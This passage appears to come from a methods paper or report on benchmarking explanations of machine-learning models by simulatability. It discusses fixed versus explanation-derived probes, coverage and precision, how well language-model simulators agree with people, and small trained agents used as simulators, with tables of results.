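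The scoring rule may hide part of the effect because it gives half credit to an edit that changes the classifier's estimated probability by less than 0.01. If a simulator tested a false claim about glucose by editing glucose, the retrained classifier's estimate would not change, but the claim would still earn half a point. A more direct test would score each explanation against both the original and the retrained classifier, on cases where the two respond differently.

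### Fixed probes and probes taken from the explanation

The worked example uses the same probes for every explanation. Kim and colleagues derive their probes from the claims in each explanation, and they say that a fixed set would complement this approach. Fixed probes keep the difficulty the same across explanations and make it easy to measure accuracy without an explanation. But an explanation may not address many of them, and the simulator then has to fall back on its prior. Probes taken from the explanation test what it claims, but a cautious explainer can make only easy claims.

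Even on a fixed set of follow-up questions, a simulator can score well without using the explanation. In the first study by Hong and Roth, the models changed their answer on 35% of follow-up questions with added background and 53% of those with a reversed condition. A simulator that always repeated the original answer would therefore be right on 65% of the first set and 47% of the second. A benchmark should report the score of such a simple strategy for each set of questions.

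To measure how much of a fixed set an explanation covers, a tester can let the simulator decline to predict when the explanation implies nothing. Coverage is then the share of probes it attempts, and precision is its accuracy on those. If refusals count as errors,

overall accuracy = coverage × precision

If refusals count as coin tosses on a yes/no question,

overall accuracy = coverage × precision + (1 − coverage)/2

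How a benchmark scores refusals can change the result considerably. In one of Hong and Roth's conditions, GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 had also written. Adding GPT-4's chain of thought raised coverage from 76.8% to 91.9% and precision from 86.0% to 88.1%. Overall accuracy rises by 14.9 points if refusals count as errors, as they did in Hong and Roth's scoring, but by only about 7.4 points if each refusal counts as half correct.

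Reporting coverage and precision separately avoids having to choose between them. Suppose one explanation covers 20 of the 60 disagreement probes in the credit example and leads to 19 correct predictions, while another covers all 60 and leads to 48. The first has a precision of 0.95 and a coverage of 0.33, and the second has a precision of 0.80 and a coverage of 1.00. The first is more reliable when it applies, but the second describes much more of what distinguishes the two models.

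For probes taken from the explanation, coverage in this sense is always close to complete, because the probes were chosen to fit the explanation. The best solution is to use both kinds of probe, measuring precision with those taken from the explanation and coverage with the fixed set. Where resources don't allow both, a measure of how varied the probes are, such as Chen and colleagues' generality, is a partial substitute.

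### Do language-model simulators agree with people?

The most direct test of an explanation meant for people is whether it helps them predict what the model will do. But testing people is slow and expensive. People also have prior knowledge of the world, and *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) notes that it is difficult to ensure they use the explanation instead.

Language models are cheaper than people, but the recent evidence that they make the same predictions is weak. Hong and Roth compared the yes/no predictions of their two simulators with those of their volunteers, and the table shows the share that matched.

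| Follow-up questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no explanation | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with explanation | GPT-4.1, no explanation | GPT-4.1, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.531 | 0.540 | 0.560 | 0.600 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.469 | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.540 |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 0.612 | 0.560 | 0.640 | 0.740 |
| Condition reversed | 0.347 | 0.300 | 0.340 | 0.600 |
| Background added | 0.776 | 0.820 | 0.660 | 0.480 |
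| Related word | 0.735 | 0.740 | 0.600 | 0.480 |
| "All" changed to "some" and similar | 0.735 | 0.740 | 0.720 | 0.520 |

Average agreement with people was about 0.60 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.57 for GPT-4.1, with or without explanations, compared with 0.50 expected by chance. The stronger simulator, GPT-4.1, was no closer to people overall, and explanations moved it closer to them on some kinds of question and further away on others. With about 50 questions of each kind, the result for any one kind could be off by 14 points, so the averages are more reliable.

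Agreement between language models cannot replace agreement with people. In Poché and colleagues' study, three simulators, Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4, made the same prediction about 85% of the time, but they may have agreed because they solved the task in the same way. On a dataset of film reviews, the simulators' predictions matched the correct labels almost every time, whatever explanation they received. Explanations usually led to small gains, but this pattern reversed with a fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B.

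Poché and colleagues recommend using several simulators, preferring the more capable ones and reporting each one's results separately. They also advise repeating the test with enough random samples and reporting effect sizes as well as statistical significance. A single sample in their study gave only 20 predictions, so one prediction could move the score by five points. They pooled five samples for each estimate. All their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no extended reasoning, and larger models may make better use of explanations.

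### Small trained agents as simulators

A small model trained for the purpose is another option. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* trained a separate agent for each kind of explanation and compared its accuracy with people's on three tasks: predicting a model's output, predicting whether the output would rise if one feature increased, and detecting faulty training data. In the faulty data, the average age replaced the real ages of some high earners.

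For the first task, the researchers used Hase and Bansal's results. For the last two, they ran their own studies with 80 online workers each, 20 for each kind of information shown. Each worker practised on 15 questions with feedback and then answered 15 more. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, so those effects serve as its explanation.

| Task | Information shown | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
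|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Predict the effect of an increase | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's output only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

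The agents' figures come from the largest setting in each experiment (1,000 training examples for the first two tasks and 1,000 cases per question for the third). Large differences between explanations also appeared in people's scores, but small ones did not. On the second task, the agent and people both scored far higher with LIME than in any other condition. The agent did slightly better with SHAP than with GAM, and slightly better with GAM than with no explanation. People's scores were in the opposite order, though those differences were not statistically significant. LIME's advantage over no explanation was also larger for the agent (39 points) than for people (21 points).

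The first task is weaker evidence than it appears because the agent saw an explanation of the same case whose output it had to predict. Hase and Bansal's forward test avoids this shortcut, but the human figures combine results from that test and their counterfactual test. The researchers who trained the agent present such agents as a way to choose which explanations to test on people, and warn against treating an agent's accuracy as an estimate of human accuracy.

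Researchers still use trained agents in place of people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains an agent with the same architecture as the target model and uses its scores to approximate how useful explanations are to people. It justifies this by citing earlier work that found a correlation between simulatability and human ratings of usefulness. The results in the table support using agent scores this way for large differences at most.

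A small agent trained from scratch helps separate task knowledge from model knowledge because it starts with no knowledge of credit. But it needs explanations in a fixed numerical form, such as one importance score per feature. For explanations in prose, the simulator has to be a person or a language model. A sensible compromise is to use a language model for all the probes and people for the disagreement probes. The credit example has only 60 of those, and they are the ones that distinguish the two models.

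### When is a familiar table still the right choice?

Poché and colleagues recommend new or difficult tasks that a simulator cannot easily solve from prior knowledge. But the target model can also do poorly on a difficult task, and its mistakes may follow no rule that an explanation could describe. On the emotion labels, where explanations helped most, the target model's F1 score was only 0.541 out of a possible 1.

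Tabular datasets on familiar subjects are useful for comparing new explainers with old ones. Kim and colleagues used their three datasets partly because an earlier system, TalkToModel, answers questions only about tabular models. The retrained-model control also works best on a familiar subject, because the designer can more easily choose a feature that the tool-free explainer is likely to emphasize wrongly because of prior knowledge.

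The design also depends on the benchmark's purpose. A bank that wants to know whether explanations help its loan officers predict its classifier should test the explanations on loan applications, with officers who already know about lending. If an explanation helps partly by teaching the officers about credit, the score over a representative set of applications should include that benefit. If the bank also wants to know whether the explanations describe its own classifier, it can train a second one on the same records and report results for the applications on which the two disagree.
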